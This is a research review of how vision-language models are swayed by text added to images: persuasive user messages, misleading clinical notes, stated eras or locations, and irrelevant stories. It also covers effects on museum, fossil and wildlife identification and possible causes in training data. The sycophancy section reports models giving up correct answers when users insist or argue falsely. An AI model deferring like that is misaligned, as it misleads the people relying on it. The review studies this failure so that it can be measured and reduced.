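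For each question, the researchers chose the wrong option that the models had found most plausible on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four messages in support of it. One photograph, for example, shows birds, and the question is what position the highest bird is in. The correct answer is "flight" and the chosen wrong answer is "sitting". The messages use different styles:

- Insistence, which repeats that the answer is "sitting" and calls this undeniable.
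- Argument, which points to folded wings and a lack of motion blur that the picture does not show.
- Claimed expertise, in which the writer poses as a data scientist who has analysed the image.
- Emotion, which describes the calm and tranquillity of the resting bird.

The model received each message after answering correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The difference between 100% and each accuracy in the table is the share of correct answers lost.

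| Accuracy after one message (Zhang and colleagues) | Insistence | Argument | Claimed expertise | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6% | 45.4% | 58.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
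| Average of eleven models | 50.9% | 43.5% | 51.3% | 61.5% |

On average, the models lost about 48% of their correct answers after one message. Persuasive content had no consistent effect across models. GPT-4o changed almost three-quarters of its answers when the user simply insisted, but only a fifth when the user gave an argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, and GPT-4o mini was swayed by every type of message.

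A capable model may resist a false argument more easily than insistence without reasons, because the argument contains claims that the model can check against the picture. For example, if the message mentions folded wings but the bird's wings are spread, the mismatch is evidence that the message is wrong. This would explain the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody has tested it directly.

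All four kinds of message also stated that the answer should be the wrong option, "not" the correct one, so each asserted a wrong answer and explicitly rejected what the model had just said. The study did not test a neutral remark or a simple request to check the answer. Some of the loss may therefore come from a tendency to give way to any objection from the user. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes, and each result comes from a single run.

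A model could do well on the original questions and still change most of its correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 86.7% of the 2,000 questions correctly, the fifth-best score among the eleven models, but kept only 18.3% of those correct answers after up to four rounds of messages. A museum or survey that chooses a model by its accuracy on neutral prompts could therefore pick one that is easy to mislead.

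### Text that is merely present

A false claim suggests a wrong answer, so its effect combines the influence of what it states with the influence of having any text beside the image. Separating the two requires text that doesn't suggest a wrong answer. The true sentences in the contextual sycophancy experiment nearly meet this requirement, and they lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL Thinking by 8 to 14 points on the odd pictures. If the sentences were in fact true, these models lost accuracy from text that should have helped them.

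Goyal and colleagues built ENTRAP-VL to study this question more systematically, though they report no model results. In 800 of its items, an image and a question come with eight types of added text. One item shows a white bed and asks what colour it is:

| Type of added text in ENTRAP-VL | Example for the white bed |
|---|---|
| True of the scene | "Two pillows on the bed are blue." |
| False of the scene, but possible | "The bed is made of glass." |
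| General fact about something associated with the scene | "Lamps provide ambient lighting." |
| General fact about something unrelated | "Masks help prevent infections." |
| One associated word | "Lamps" |
| One unrelated word | "Masks" |
| Impossible claim about the scene | "Beds can be squeezed like a sponge." |
| Impossible claim about something unrelated | "Electric fans reverse gravity." |

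Each item has three statements of every type, so the text half alone allows 19,200 tests. The other 700 items reverse the roles of text and image. Each pairs a question that a model can answer without a picture, such as which large grey animal has a trunk and tusks, with a picture of an elephant, a rhinoceros or a truck. A tester can then compare how strongly the same model reacts to unnecessary text and to unnecessary images.

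Goyal and colleagues propose comparing the probability of the added content with that of the correct answer, and checking how each changes when the text is present. One such measure is the shift $m_c - m_0$ from the tooth example, with the added content in place of "mammoth" and the correct answer in place of "elephant". It can detect an influence too weak to change the answer. That sensitivity is necessary because many of the sentences contain no rival answer. A model is unlikely to say that the bed's colour is "lamps", even if the word strongly influenced it. Other items do supply a rival, such as the one that misquotes the doormat. Averaging over both kinds would hide the difference between distracting a model and misleading it, and the dataset's documentation recommends reporting each type separately.

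Irrelevant text can also be a story-like introduction, as in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* by Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026). Fuzzing is a software-testing method that automatically alters inputs to find failures. The study has 2,170 questions. In two that the researchers describe, a long, atmospheric story precedes a simple request to read the writing in a picture.

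In the first example, the story is about an autumn afternoon and the picture shows a greeting card that reads "FELICIDADES" (congratulations). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro read it correctly, but LLaVA-1.6-34B answered "FELIZ NAVIDAD" (merry Christmas). In the second, the story describes a dim warehouse with a secretive history, and the task is to copy the label on a box with hyphens between the words. The label reads "ESTE LADO ARRIBA" (this side up). Gemini 3 Flash and an InternVL3.5 model copied it as requested, but Gemini 3 Pro wrote a label that named cargo.

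Zhou, Song and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the stories, but two cases can't establish this when nobody tested the models on the same pictures without the stories. An autumn afternoon is a weak reason to expect a Christmas card, and LLaVA might have misread the card even without the story. The card's colours, which the researchers also mention, may have influenced the model more than the text did.

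One category of questions in the study, which includes the two stories, tests whether a model distorts the context or instructions it receives. Gemini 3 Flash made errors on 25.9% of the unaltered questions, GPT-5.2 on 27.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B on 22.9%. The researchers then used an automatic search to find the alterations that caused the most errors. These raised the error rates to 73.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 74.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only to 30.7% for GPT-5.2.

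GPT-5.2 was clearly harder to disturb, but the text was only one possible cause of disturbance, because the alterations could include stickers on the image and several copies of the same picture as well as irrelevant sentences and references to false authorities. Across the whole set, they made the average prompt about 17 times longer. One example changes a question about the colour of a car to "At dusk, what color is the car?" "At dusk" is similar to a stated era or habitat, but the same item also darkens the picture, and the study gives no separate result for such phrases.

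### Do larger models resist better?

The effect of model size may depend on the kind of text. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured contextual entrainment in two families of text-only language models, Cerebras-GPT (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and Pythia (14 million to 12 billion). The largest models were four times as resistant to false claims as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary words from the prompt. Both trends followed a power law, so each doubling of model size multiplied the effect by a constant factor.

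If those ratios apply to Cerebras-GPT, whose largest model is about 117 times the size of its smallest, a tenfold increase in size would roughly halve the influence of a false claim and raise the copying of arbitrary words by about 40%. These models had no images to check a claim against and are small by 2026 standards, so the figures can't be applied directly to current VLMs.

The results for persuasive messages match the first trend. In every open model family that Zhang and colleagues tested, the larger models kept more of their correct answers after one message. The share kept rose from 42.1% for InternVL3 with 1 billion parameters to 64.7% with 8 billion, from 30.3% for Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion to 64.4% with 7 billion, and from 49.6% for LLaVA-OneVision with half a billion to 59.1% with 7 billion.

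No comparable experiment has tested the second trend in VLMs. In the context category of the fuzzing study, the standard instruction-tuned InternVL3.5 models made fewer errors at 38 billion parameters (26.5%) than at 8 billion (35.9%), so this result doesn't suggest that larger models are more easily distracted. But that category counts wrong answers, while entrainment is a change in probability. A word that becomes twice as likely after appearing in the prompt may still be too unlikely to become the answer.

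Model size could have two opposing effects on the response to a sentence such as "Found in Ice Age gravel". A larger model may be better at noticing that the picture contradicts the implied label, but it may also know more about the Ice Age and so have stronger associations with it. The text-only study did not test hints that depend on such knowledge.

### From a stated answer to a stated era

The largest and most consistent effects came from text that named a specific wrong answer and presented it as a fact about the image. Falsehood alone does not explain these results, because a model has no separate signal that a note is false. The same readiness to follow preliminary notes raised accuracy when the notes were correct and lowered it when they were wrong. The text also did not need to be persuasive, since GPT-4o yielded to insistence far more often than to argument.

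An era phrase doesn't do that. "Found in Ice Age gravel" gives a reason to expect a mammoth but never states that the tooth is one. Among the texts in these experiments, the nearest equivalent is the reason for an X-ray. It suggests what the doctor expects to find, whereas a preliminary note states what someone has already seen. Lee and colleagues tested both on the same images:

| Accuracy on all 240 X-rays (Lee and colleagues) | Image only | Misleading reason for the scan | Misleading preliminary note |
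|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 25.8% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 20.4% | 11.7% |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 35.8% | 33.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.0% | 25.0% | 9.2% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.7% | 17.9% | 12.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.7% | 12.9% | 6.2% |

The three closed models lost at most 2.5 points from a misleading reason, but 10 to 20 from a misleading note. MedGemma and InternVL3 lost almost 14 points from the same misleading reasons. These false hints were clear enough to notice, since the second radiologist checked 51 of them and judged that all implied the false finding. The net losses hide some changes, because a model can lose one correct answer and gain another, but they suggest that a hint is much weaker than a statement for some models and nearly as strong for others.

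That is a reason to expect a plain era phrase to change fewer labels than the largest figures here, such as the 65% flip rate for notes. The weaker claims, which left GPT-5.1's accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, support the same expectation. An era phrase may still have more influence than its mild wording suggests. A model can check "the wings are folded" against the picture, but it can't use a picture of a tooth on a table to refute a statement about where someone found it. In the food experiment, prompts such as a mention of lunch at a restaurant of the wrong cuisine lowered the stronger models' accuracy even though they named no dish.

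Museum labels often give both an identification and a setting, as in "mammoth molar, Ice Age gravel." If a model repeats "mammoth" after reading this label, the identification alone could be responsible, so the answer would not show whether the era had any effect.

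## Reports from fieldwork, collections and other uses

Few people who use VLMs at work run a neutral prompt for comparison, but pathology is an exception. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* reports that PathChat, a 2024 assistant for reading tissue images, chose the right diagnosis 78.1% of the time from images alone and 89.5% of the time with clinical context. The gain shows that PathChat could use relevant context, but not how it would respond to a false medical history. Most reports from biology, palaeontology and archaeology don't compare results with and without context.

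### Animals "seen in Colombia"

*Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 10,000 iNaturalist photographs of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles. All 1,690 species in the sample occur in Colombia, and every prompt included the sentence "The animal was seen in Colombia." GPT-5.2 had to name a family, genus and species even when the identification was uncertain.

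It named the right species for 948 photographs, or 9.5%. Accuracy ranged from 2.6% for amphibians to 18.9% for reptiles. The sampling gave rarely photographed genera as much weight as commonly photographed ones, so accuracy on a typical Colombian wildlife photograph could be higher.

Paez Salamanca reports that accuracy rose with the number of photographs of a species on iNaturalist and was generally lower for recently described species. But some of the fitted values are hard to reconcile with the raw counts. The fitted accuracy for mammals with few photographs is 41.0%, yet GPT-5.2 identified only 17.2% of all the mammals correctly. The fitted curves give more weight to confident answers, but this could raise the overall figure to 23% at most.

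The study had no run that left out the country, so it can't show whether naming Colombia helped, hurt or made no difference. Repeat runs with Claude and Gemini models used the same country context. The sentence was also false for some photographs, because they came from a worldwide pool. A bird that winters in Colombia might have been photographed in a Canadian garden. The sentence was still a fair guide to the species, but the background could contradict it.

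Paez Salamanca also warns that a place name may influence a model's answer without ruling out species that don't live there. The warning is based on earlier literature and one field case, not on the 10,000 photographs. In May 2026, a conservation group's camera trap in northern Colombia recorded a small mammal. Given the country and a description of the animal, ChatGPT suggested *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a raccoon relative whose known range ends in Panama. An expert identified the animal as an opossum, *Metachirus myosuros*.

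Paez Salamanca concludes that ChatGPT favoured visual resemblance over geography. The model may instead have given too much weight to the prompt's description and too little to the stated country. The description mentioned a long tail and possible banding, and a ringed tail is typical of *Bassariscus*. Testing the photograph with the country alone and then with the description alone could have distinguished between these explanations.

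The 10,000 answers could also test the warning about place names if someone counted how many of the wrong ones named species absent from Colombia. Paez Salamanca instead sorted the errors by how distantly the named animal was related to the correct one. In the median fish family, 18.8% of the wrong answers named an animal that wasn't a fish, and a place name is unlikely to cause errors that large.

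### A fossil with its age supplied

In March 2026, Gibson and Dunagan reported in *Using Discriminative AI to Identify Fossil Problematica from the Coon Creek Formation* how five AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, NoteGPT and Perplexity) interpreted two puzzling finds from Tennessee. One was part of the skull of an unknown vertebrate. The prompt described its interlocking triangular plates and gave the rock formation, region and age (Campanian, a stage of the Late Cretaceous). The systems also received two images and had to suggest five to ten identifications.

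The top suggestions were a pycnodont (an extinct type of fish), a marine turtle and a large predatory bony fish. All three are plausible for a Late Cretaceous sea, but the skull remains unidentified, so the suggestions can't be checked. Gibson and Dunagan report no run without the formation and age. A run without the image would also have been useful, because a system could suggest a turtle and two fishes from the deposit's age and marine setting alone.

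The other find was a cobble that may be a gastrolith, a stone that an animal swallowed. The first prompt gave six images, including views through a microscope, and asked for the rock type. Some answers misleadingly mentioned foliation (layering) and glaucophane, a mineral that forms under high pressure. The age constraint came only in the last step, so it probably didn't cause these errors.

The researchers focused their follow-up prompts on arkose, a sandstone rich in feldspar, and the systems suggested source areas such as the Colorado Front Range. These suggestions are weak evidence of what the systems could infer from the pictures, because they depended partly on how the researchers had narrowed the question.

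### Chatbots and ancient disease

Mongillo, Vescovo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Paleopathology*, compared three chatbots (ChatGPT 5.0 Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Copilot 365) with three expert anthropologists on two archaeological bones with lesions, one from the spine and the other a kneecap. The chatbots and anthropologists agreed fully on the spine and partly on the kneecap.

The abstract mentions "prompt sensitivity" but doesn't specify what context the prompts contained or describe a comparison without context. The finding therefore can't be attributed to a stated era and could reflect neutral rewording.

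If the chatbots and experts were both given a burial date or site history, their diagnoses might agree partly because that information made one disease more likely. Even with a clear record of the prompts, two cases are too few to estimate accuracy.

### One engineer's factory monitor

The engineer who tried to detect idle factory workers is unusual in blaming context for a model's errors. The 2025 account is a single anecdote without figures. The original prompt described the scene, explained what counted as work and listed visible signs of idleness, such as standing still. The model nevertheless labelled a motionless, yawning person as working, which the engineer attributed to the person's uniform and the factory setting.

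The picture itself shows a uniform and a factory, so the model might have made the same mistake without the written description. The engineer reports no run that removed only the description. The fix was to tell the model to ignore the scene, clothing and equipment and focus on body pose and hand movement. The engineer says this corrected nearly all the cases where the model had missed an idle worker.

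The account doesn't name the model, give the number of images or report how often the new prompt labelled busy people as idle. A worker watching a gauge may also stand still, so ignoring the equipment could replace one error with another. The anecdote is a good reason to test a detailed prompt against a shorter one, but it doesn't show how often context causes such errors.

### Fossil tools without a prompt

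Naturalis, the Dutch natural history museum, has released fossil identification tools that take no text input. In *AI, citizen science data and expert opinions*, Eijkelboom, Hogeweg and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary image classifiers to name the body part and the animal. They used more than 46,000 standardized photographs from museums and private collections, and more than 74,000 from Oervondstchecker.nl, a website where the public uploads finds. The finds came from the Netherlands and the southern North Sea.

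| Accuracy of classifiers trained on both sources (Eijkelboom and colleagues) | Standardized collection photographs | Photographs from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Body part | 88.0% | 63.7% |
| Animal | 89.8% | 58.0% |

A finder can't bias these classifiers by typing "Ice Age", but they still favor common labels. Eijkelboom and colleagues examined 100 test examples, mostly photographs from the public, and found that the classifier's label differed from the reference label in 45. In 13 of these, the classifier's label was more specific, and six of those 13 labels were "woolly mammoth". Across the whole test set, common labels such as "mammal" and "woolly mammoth" were overrepresented among the wrong answers.

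The collection also determines which answers are possible. The training images mostly show Ice Age and later finds from one region, so they probably include no molars from modern Asian elephants. Given a photo of one, the classifier would still have to choose from its list of labels, and would likely choose "mammoth". This bias would come from the training data rather than from the user.

Written context may also have influenced the training labels. Volunteer experts identified the public's finds from photographs and descriptions. If a description led a volunteer to name the wrong animal, the classifier could learn that error even though it receives only the photographs.

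Leaving out context makes finds harder to identify, particularly damaged ones. In the sample of 100, half the objects were less than a quarter complete. Such fragments may fit several animals, and a reliable findspot helps most in those cases. Oervondstchecker.nl stores coordinates and descriptions, but the classifiers don't use them.

Although a classifier can work without a findspot, archaeologists need it to understand how people used a site. The Portable Antiquities Scheme (2024), which records archaeological finds made by the public in England and Wales, considers an object without a findspot to lack "key archaeological information".

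### Wrong records

If a model labels a threatened animal as a common one, a survey may underestimate the site's conservation value, which can affect decisions about the site. Paez Salamanca documents wrong and outdated names, including one for a porcupine species that zoologists described only in 2025. An expert corrected the opossum's identification. The harm to conservation is an inference, because the study doesn't trace any AI error to a changed conservation decision.

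Paez Salamanca recommends checking suggested names against lists of species known from the country. This check would have caught *Bassariscus*, which doesn't occur in Colombia. It would be much less effective against errors that fit the stated context. If the word "Colombia" led a model to choose the wrong Colombian species, the name would pass. A curator who checks "mammoth" against a record of Ice Age gravel has the same problem, because the record that caused the error also makes the label look plausible.

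Rare finds could be missed in a similar way. Nature Today's *AI helps beachcombers identify fossils* describes AI handling common finds while experts concentrate on unusual ones. This works only if the AI detects the unusual finds. A rare bone labelled "woolly mammoth" with high confidence might never reach an expert, though Eijkelboom and colleagues don't report such a case.

### False confirmation for finders

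People who find a possible fossil or meteorite often have an identification in mind before they ask for help. The American Museum of Natural History's *Fossil Identification* describes river-worn rocks that people mistake for dinosaur eggs and fossil corals that they mistake for dinosaur teeth. According to the Monnig Meteorite Gallery's *I Think I Found a Meteorite*, less than 1% of the suspected meteorites that amateurs brought to the gallery were real.

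At that rate, most claims are false, so even a small bias toward accepting them would produce many false confirmations. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 submitted rocks are meteorites, and a model confirms all 10 but also accepts the finder's claim for 10% of the others. It would confirm 109 rocks as meteorites, and only 10 of those confirmations, about 9%, would be correct. The 10% acceptance rate is invented for illustration.

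Some human experts limit this influence by refusing some of the context. In Washington University in St. Louis' *What to do if you think that you have found a meteorite*, a specialist asks for clear photographs and refuses to read long accounts of how someone found a rock, but still wants to know why the finder thinks it is a meteorite. The photographs can confirm or contradict those reasons, whereas the story of the discovery is usually impossible to check.

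None of these museum and university pages documents a chatbot confirming a false find. The risk is inferred from the high rate of mistaken claims and from experiments in which VLMs accepted false locations or gave in to users who insisted on a wrong answer.

### Wrong labels reused as data

Museum labels made without AI can also be wrong. Eijkelboom and colleagues asked ten experts to identify 70 objects, some from photographs and some in person. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.76 for the body part but only 0.33 for the species. The museum had labelled one foot bone "moose", but eight of the ten experts identified it as a giant deer, an extinct species.

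A classifier trained on such labels may reproduce their errors and still score well. For 20 photographed museum objects, the researchers calculated a penalty that grew with the distance between the answer and the reference on the tree of life. The classifier trained only on standardized collection photographs received 30 penalty points when museum labels were the reference, fewer than any expert, but 50 when the reference was the experts' majority view, more than nine of the ten experts. Its advantage therefore depended on treating the museum labels as correct.

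Doubtful labels in training data are a documented problem. VLMs' context-consistent errors will probably add to them, though this is an inference. Suppose a gravel pit yields 90 mammoth teeth and 10 elephant teeth, so the true odds are 9:1. If a VLM labels four of the elephant teeth as mammoth because of the findspot, the catalogue will list 94 mammoth teeth and six elephant teeth, or nearly 16:1. Anyone who used the catalogue to set the prior for the next tooth would then give the findspot too much weight, even if their reasoning was otherwise sound.

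## Evidence on causes in training data and model internals

A wrong "mammoth" label looks the same whatever caused it, so a flip rate can't show why a model makes the error. The possible causes are easier to tell apart with a simplified formula for the margin $m$, the model's log-odds of mammoth against elephant:

$$m = \pi(\text{text}) + a\,x_{\text{shape}} + b\,x_{\text{stains}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the log-odds from the text alone. The two $x$ terms are the evidence for mammoth from the tooth's shape and from its stains, and $a$ and $b$ are the model's weights on that evidence. If the two kinds of evidence were independent, both weights should be 1. A stated era can bias the label by moving $\pi$ too far or by changing $a$ relative to $b$. Even a modest shift in $\pi$ can decide the label if both weights are too small.

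| Possible cause | Effect in the formula | Prediction for the elephant molar |
|---|---|---|
| Word association from training text | Moves $\pi$ | "Ice Age gravel" changes the label more often than "Marine Isotope Stage 6 gravel", a technical name for one of the Ice Age's cold periods |
| Weak use of the image | Makes $a$ and $b$ small | Blurring the tooth hardly changes the answer |
| Learned deference to users | Moves $\pi$ | The gravel sentence has less effect when the prompt attributes it to someone other than the user |
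| Copying from the prompt | Moves $\pi$ | "The Mammoth Hotel has a café" raises the probability of "mammoth", but "Ice Age gravel" does not |
| A change in which visual evidence counts | Changes $a$ relative to $b$ | Cleaning the stains off the tooth removes most of the sentence's effect on the margin |

Several of these causes could operate at once.

### Word association from training text

Articles and captions that mention the Ice Age often mention mammoths too. A model trained on them learns that the words belong together, and this can raise the probability of "mammoth" whatever the picture shows. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the strength of such a link between two words or concepts:

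$$\text{PMI}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

Suppose "Ice Age" appears in one caption in 100,000 and "mammoth" in one in 50,000. By chance, both would appear in one caption in 5 billion. If both actually appear in one in a million, they occur together 5,000 times as often as expected by chance, and the PMI is 8.5.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) calculates pointwise mutual information (PMI) for pairs of concepts in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and compares it with the accuracy of CLIP and larger multimodal models. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) examines how often single concepts occur in training data. It also counts about 22 million image-caption pairs in LAION-400M (5.3%) whose concepts don't match. A caption about mammoths beside a picture of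 something else could strengthen the link between the caption's words without teaching a model what a mammoth looks like.

Neither study examines prompts that state an era, and no known study links era-prompt errors to training frequencies. A correlation between the two would not show that training frequencies cause the errors, because mammoths really did live in the Ice Age, and a sound reasoner's shift toward "mammoth" would also follow the PMI. A better test would compare names that refer to the same period but differ in how often people use them, such as the two descriptions of the gravel in the table. A model that knows both names should treat them as nearly equal evidence.

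### How dual-encoder models represent time

A stated year can affect a dual-encoder model only if the model's vectors contain information about time, and they do. In *A Matter of Time*, Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025) tested 37 such models on 10,091 pictures of human-made objects, mostly cars and mobile phones. They encoded a phrase such as "Was built in the year 1950" for each year from 1700 to 2024. They took the year whose vector had the highest dot product with the image vector as the model's estimate of when the object first appeared.

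The best model, a version of EVA-CLIP, was off by 6.2 years on average. OpenAI's nine CLIP models were off by 6.8 to 10.6 years, and the worst of the 37 models was off by 144.5 years. Results also depended on the type of object, with the best model off by an average of 2.6 years for cars but 32.9 years for musical instruments.

The year vectors lay along a curve in roughly chronological order. When Tekaya and colleagues reduced them to one dimension, their order matched the calendar with a rank correlation of 0.96 for one CLIP model and 0.92 for an EVA-CLIP model (1 would be perfect). Image vectors fell near the same curve. About 13 dimensions, out of at least 512, held most of the information needed for dating.

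CLIP's average error fell from 48.3 years to 8.8 years when the prompt changed from a bare year to "Was built in the year". A weak response to one phrase therefore doesn't show that a model lacks information about the period.

These results show that a year in the text and the look of an object can point in similar directions, but not that a stated year changes the label a model gives an object, because none of the prompts combined a year with competing labels. The pictures covered only objects introduced between 1715 and 2024, with no bones or shells.

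### Why a shared phrase should cancel

Suppose that a text encoder combined phrases by simple addition. Before normalisation (the step that scales each vector to length 1), label $k$ would have a vector $u_k$, and "found in Ice Age gravel" would add the same vector $d$ to every label. For an image vector $v$ of length 1, the difference between the mammoth and elephant scores would be

$$v \cdot (u_M + d) - v \cdot (u_E + d) = v \cdot u_M - v \cdot u_E$$

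The term $v \cdot d$ measures how well the picture matches Ice Age gravel. It can be large, but it adds the same amount to both labels' scores, so the difference between them stays the same. The softmax depends only on that difference, so the probabilities would not change either. A phrase that acted only in this way could not affect the label, however precise the model's timeline is.

Normalisation breaks the cancellation, because CLIP divides each dot product by the length of the label's vector:

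$$s_k = \frac{v \cdot u_k + v \cdot d}{\lVert u_k + d \rVert}, \qquad \lVert u_k + d \rVert^2 = \lVert u_k \rVert^2 + 2\,u_k \cdot d + \lVert d \rVert^2$$

"Mammoth" fits the phrase better than "elephant", so $u_M \cdot d$ is probably larger than $u_E \cdot d$. If the two label vectors start with equal lengths, the mammoth sum is longer, and the division lowers its score more. The effect is easy to see with invented numbers. Let both label vectors have length 1 and $d$ have length 0.5, with $u_M \cdot d = 0.3$, $u_E \cdot d = 0.2$ and $v \cdot d = 0.1$:

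| | Score without the phrase | Sum before division | Length | Score with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.300 | 0.40 | 1.285 | 0.311 |
| Mammoth | 0.280 | 0.38 | 1.360 | 0.279 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the probability of "elephant" rises from 88% to 96%, so under these assumptions normalisation moves the label away from the era. More generally, if the label vectors start equally long, both sums are positive, and "mammoth" fits the phrase better, "mammoth" can't overtake "elephant" because "elephant" has both the larger sum and the smaller divisor.

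The label could still flip if the vectors started with different lengths. Adding $d$ turns a short vector further than a long one, so a short mammoth vector would turn further toward the phrase, and its score could rise more if the picture also matched the phrase.

The other possible cause of a flip is an interaction between the phrase and the label. A real text encoder processes "mammoth molar found in Ice Age gravel" as a whole, so the text's vector before normalisation is $u_M + d + r_M$, where $r_M$ is the difference between the actual vector and the simple sum $u_M + d$. The phrase then changes the gap between the two scores by $v \cdot (r_M - r_E)$ before normalisation, where $r_E$ is the corresponding term for the elephant label. For instance, the phrase might move the mammoth label toward pictures of fossils while hardly changing the elephant label.

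Anyone with an open CLIP model could measure this interaction by averaging the change that the phrase causes across many labels to estimate $d$, then taking each label's departure from that average as $r_k$. If word association is the cause, the largest departures should occur for labels that often share captions with the phrase. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) locates failures to combine text and image in contrastive encoders such as CLIP in the pooled and projection components, which condense each input into one vector. This fits either explanation, since both the interaction and the differences in length would appear in those components.

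Dual-encoder models such as CLIP also help rule out causes, because CLIP doesn't write answers and wasn't trained to agree with users. If a phrase mentioning gravel changes CLIP's label, the effect can occur without the model deferring to the user or copying words into an answer.

### Famous buildings and recalled dates

Generative VLMs can also recognize a subject and recall what their training text contained about it. Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, examined this with YearGuessr, a set of 55,546 photographs of buildings from 157 countries, built between 1001 and 2024. They used a year of Wikipedia page views to measure each building's fame, and counted how often models dated it to within five years:

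| Dated to within five years | Under 100 page views | Over 100,000 page views | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2% | 58.4% | +34.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.0% | 48.7% | +29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.9% | 34.2% | +17.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.8% | 43.4% | +16.6 |
| CLIP without further training | 13.5% | 8.0% | −5.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B (image classifier) | 16.6% | 12.7% | −3.9 |

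CLIP and the image classifier did worse on famous buildings, so these buildings are probably not easier to date from their appearance. The most likely explanation for the generative models' gains is therefore recall from training. This is still an inference, because page views measure public interest, not how often a building appears in training data.

Szu-Tu and colleagues treat the gap as a flaw in the models' reasoning, but recall is a good method for a user who wants the date of a famous cathedral. A model that recognizes a building can compare the date it remembers with a false one in the prompt. The problem arises with obscure subjects, such as an unidentified tooth, because the model has no remembered date to use for that comparison.

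A false era should therefore mislead models more often about obscure buildings than about famous ones. A researcher could test this directly with YearGuessr by adding a false century to the prompt and comparing how often the model's answer changes at each level of fame. Nobody appears to have done this. Very old buildings would make poor test items, because even Gemini 1.5 Pro misdated those from 1000–1150 by 387 years on average, compared with 17 years for those from 1900–1950. Szu-Tu and colleagues suggest scarce training data as one reason for the larger error.

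### Strong expectations about familiar things

Vo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that what a model has learned to expect can outweigh what a picture shows. They altered pictures of familiar subjects by giving animals an extra leg, removing chess pieces or adding stripes to flags, then asked neutral questions about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version.

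The average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Without those questions, the average would be 11.4%. The models averaged only 2.1% on animals with an extra leg.

When Vo and colleagues also wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered pictures, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. The name identified the brand correctly and didn't state a number of stripes, so it may have lowered accuracy by strengthening an expectation about that number. An era phrase could work in the same way, though the name was added to the image, not the prompt.

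An image encoder can register an extra leg, so failures in image encoding alone don't explain the errors. A linear probe, a simple classifier that tests what information a model's internal vectors contain, achieved 95.26% accuracy on leg counting using vectors from VLMs' image encoders. Probes need access to a model's internals, so this result can't come from the five closed models.

Text about the world can't explain all the errors either. In one task, the researchers drew new grids of dots or tally marks in which a single cell broke the pattern. No training text could have described these grids, yet the models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.4% of the time, and 43.5% of their answers matched the surrounding pattern. So some of the bias comes from patterns within the picture, and some errors may reflect poor counting. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, whose training included counting,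 averaged 36.0% on the benchmark and gave the familiar answer less than half as often as the five main models.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses paired questions that can distinguish what a model reads from an image from what it expects. For an image of a strawberry in an unusual colour, the questions are "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" For the molar, they could be "Which animal does this tooth come from?" and "Which animal do teeth from Ice Age gravel usually come from?" If a model can identify a clear elephant molar but answers "mammoth" to both questions, its expectation has probably overridden what the image shows.

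### Answers without an image

A model that can answer most questions from the text has little need to use the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer without images.

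These percentages overstate how much the text reveals about the answers, because they include lucky guesses. On questions with four options, for example, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 36% of that accuracy by guessing at random. But Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on a chest X-ray benchmark without its images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Guessing can't explain that result, so the questions must have contained strong clues to the answers.

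In a separate set of questions about missing images, models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When repeatedly asked to diagnose missing scans and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it reported a normal result. The request for a diagnosis may suggest disease to the model, much as "Ice Age" suggests a mammoth.

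According to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, the researchers suspect that training is responsible. VLMs start from language models that can reconstruct a plausible context from a few cues, then learn from sets of images, questions and answers. When the question gives away the answer, this training rewards a correct reply even if the model did not use the picture.

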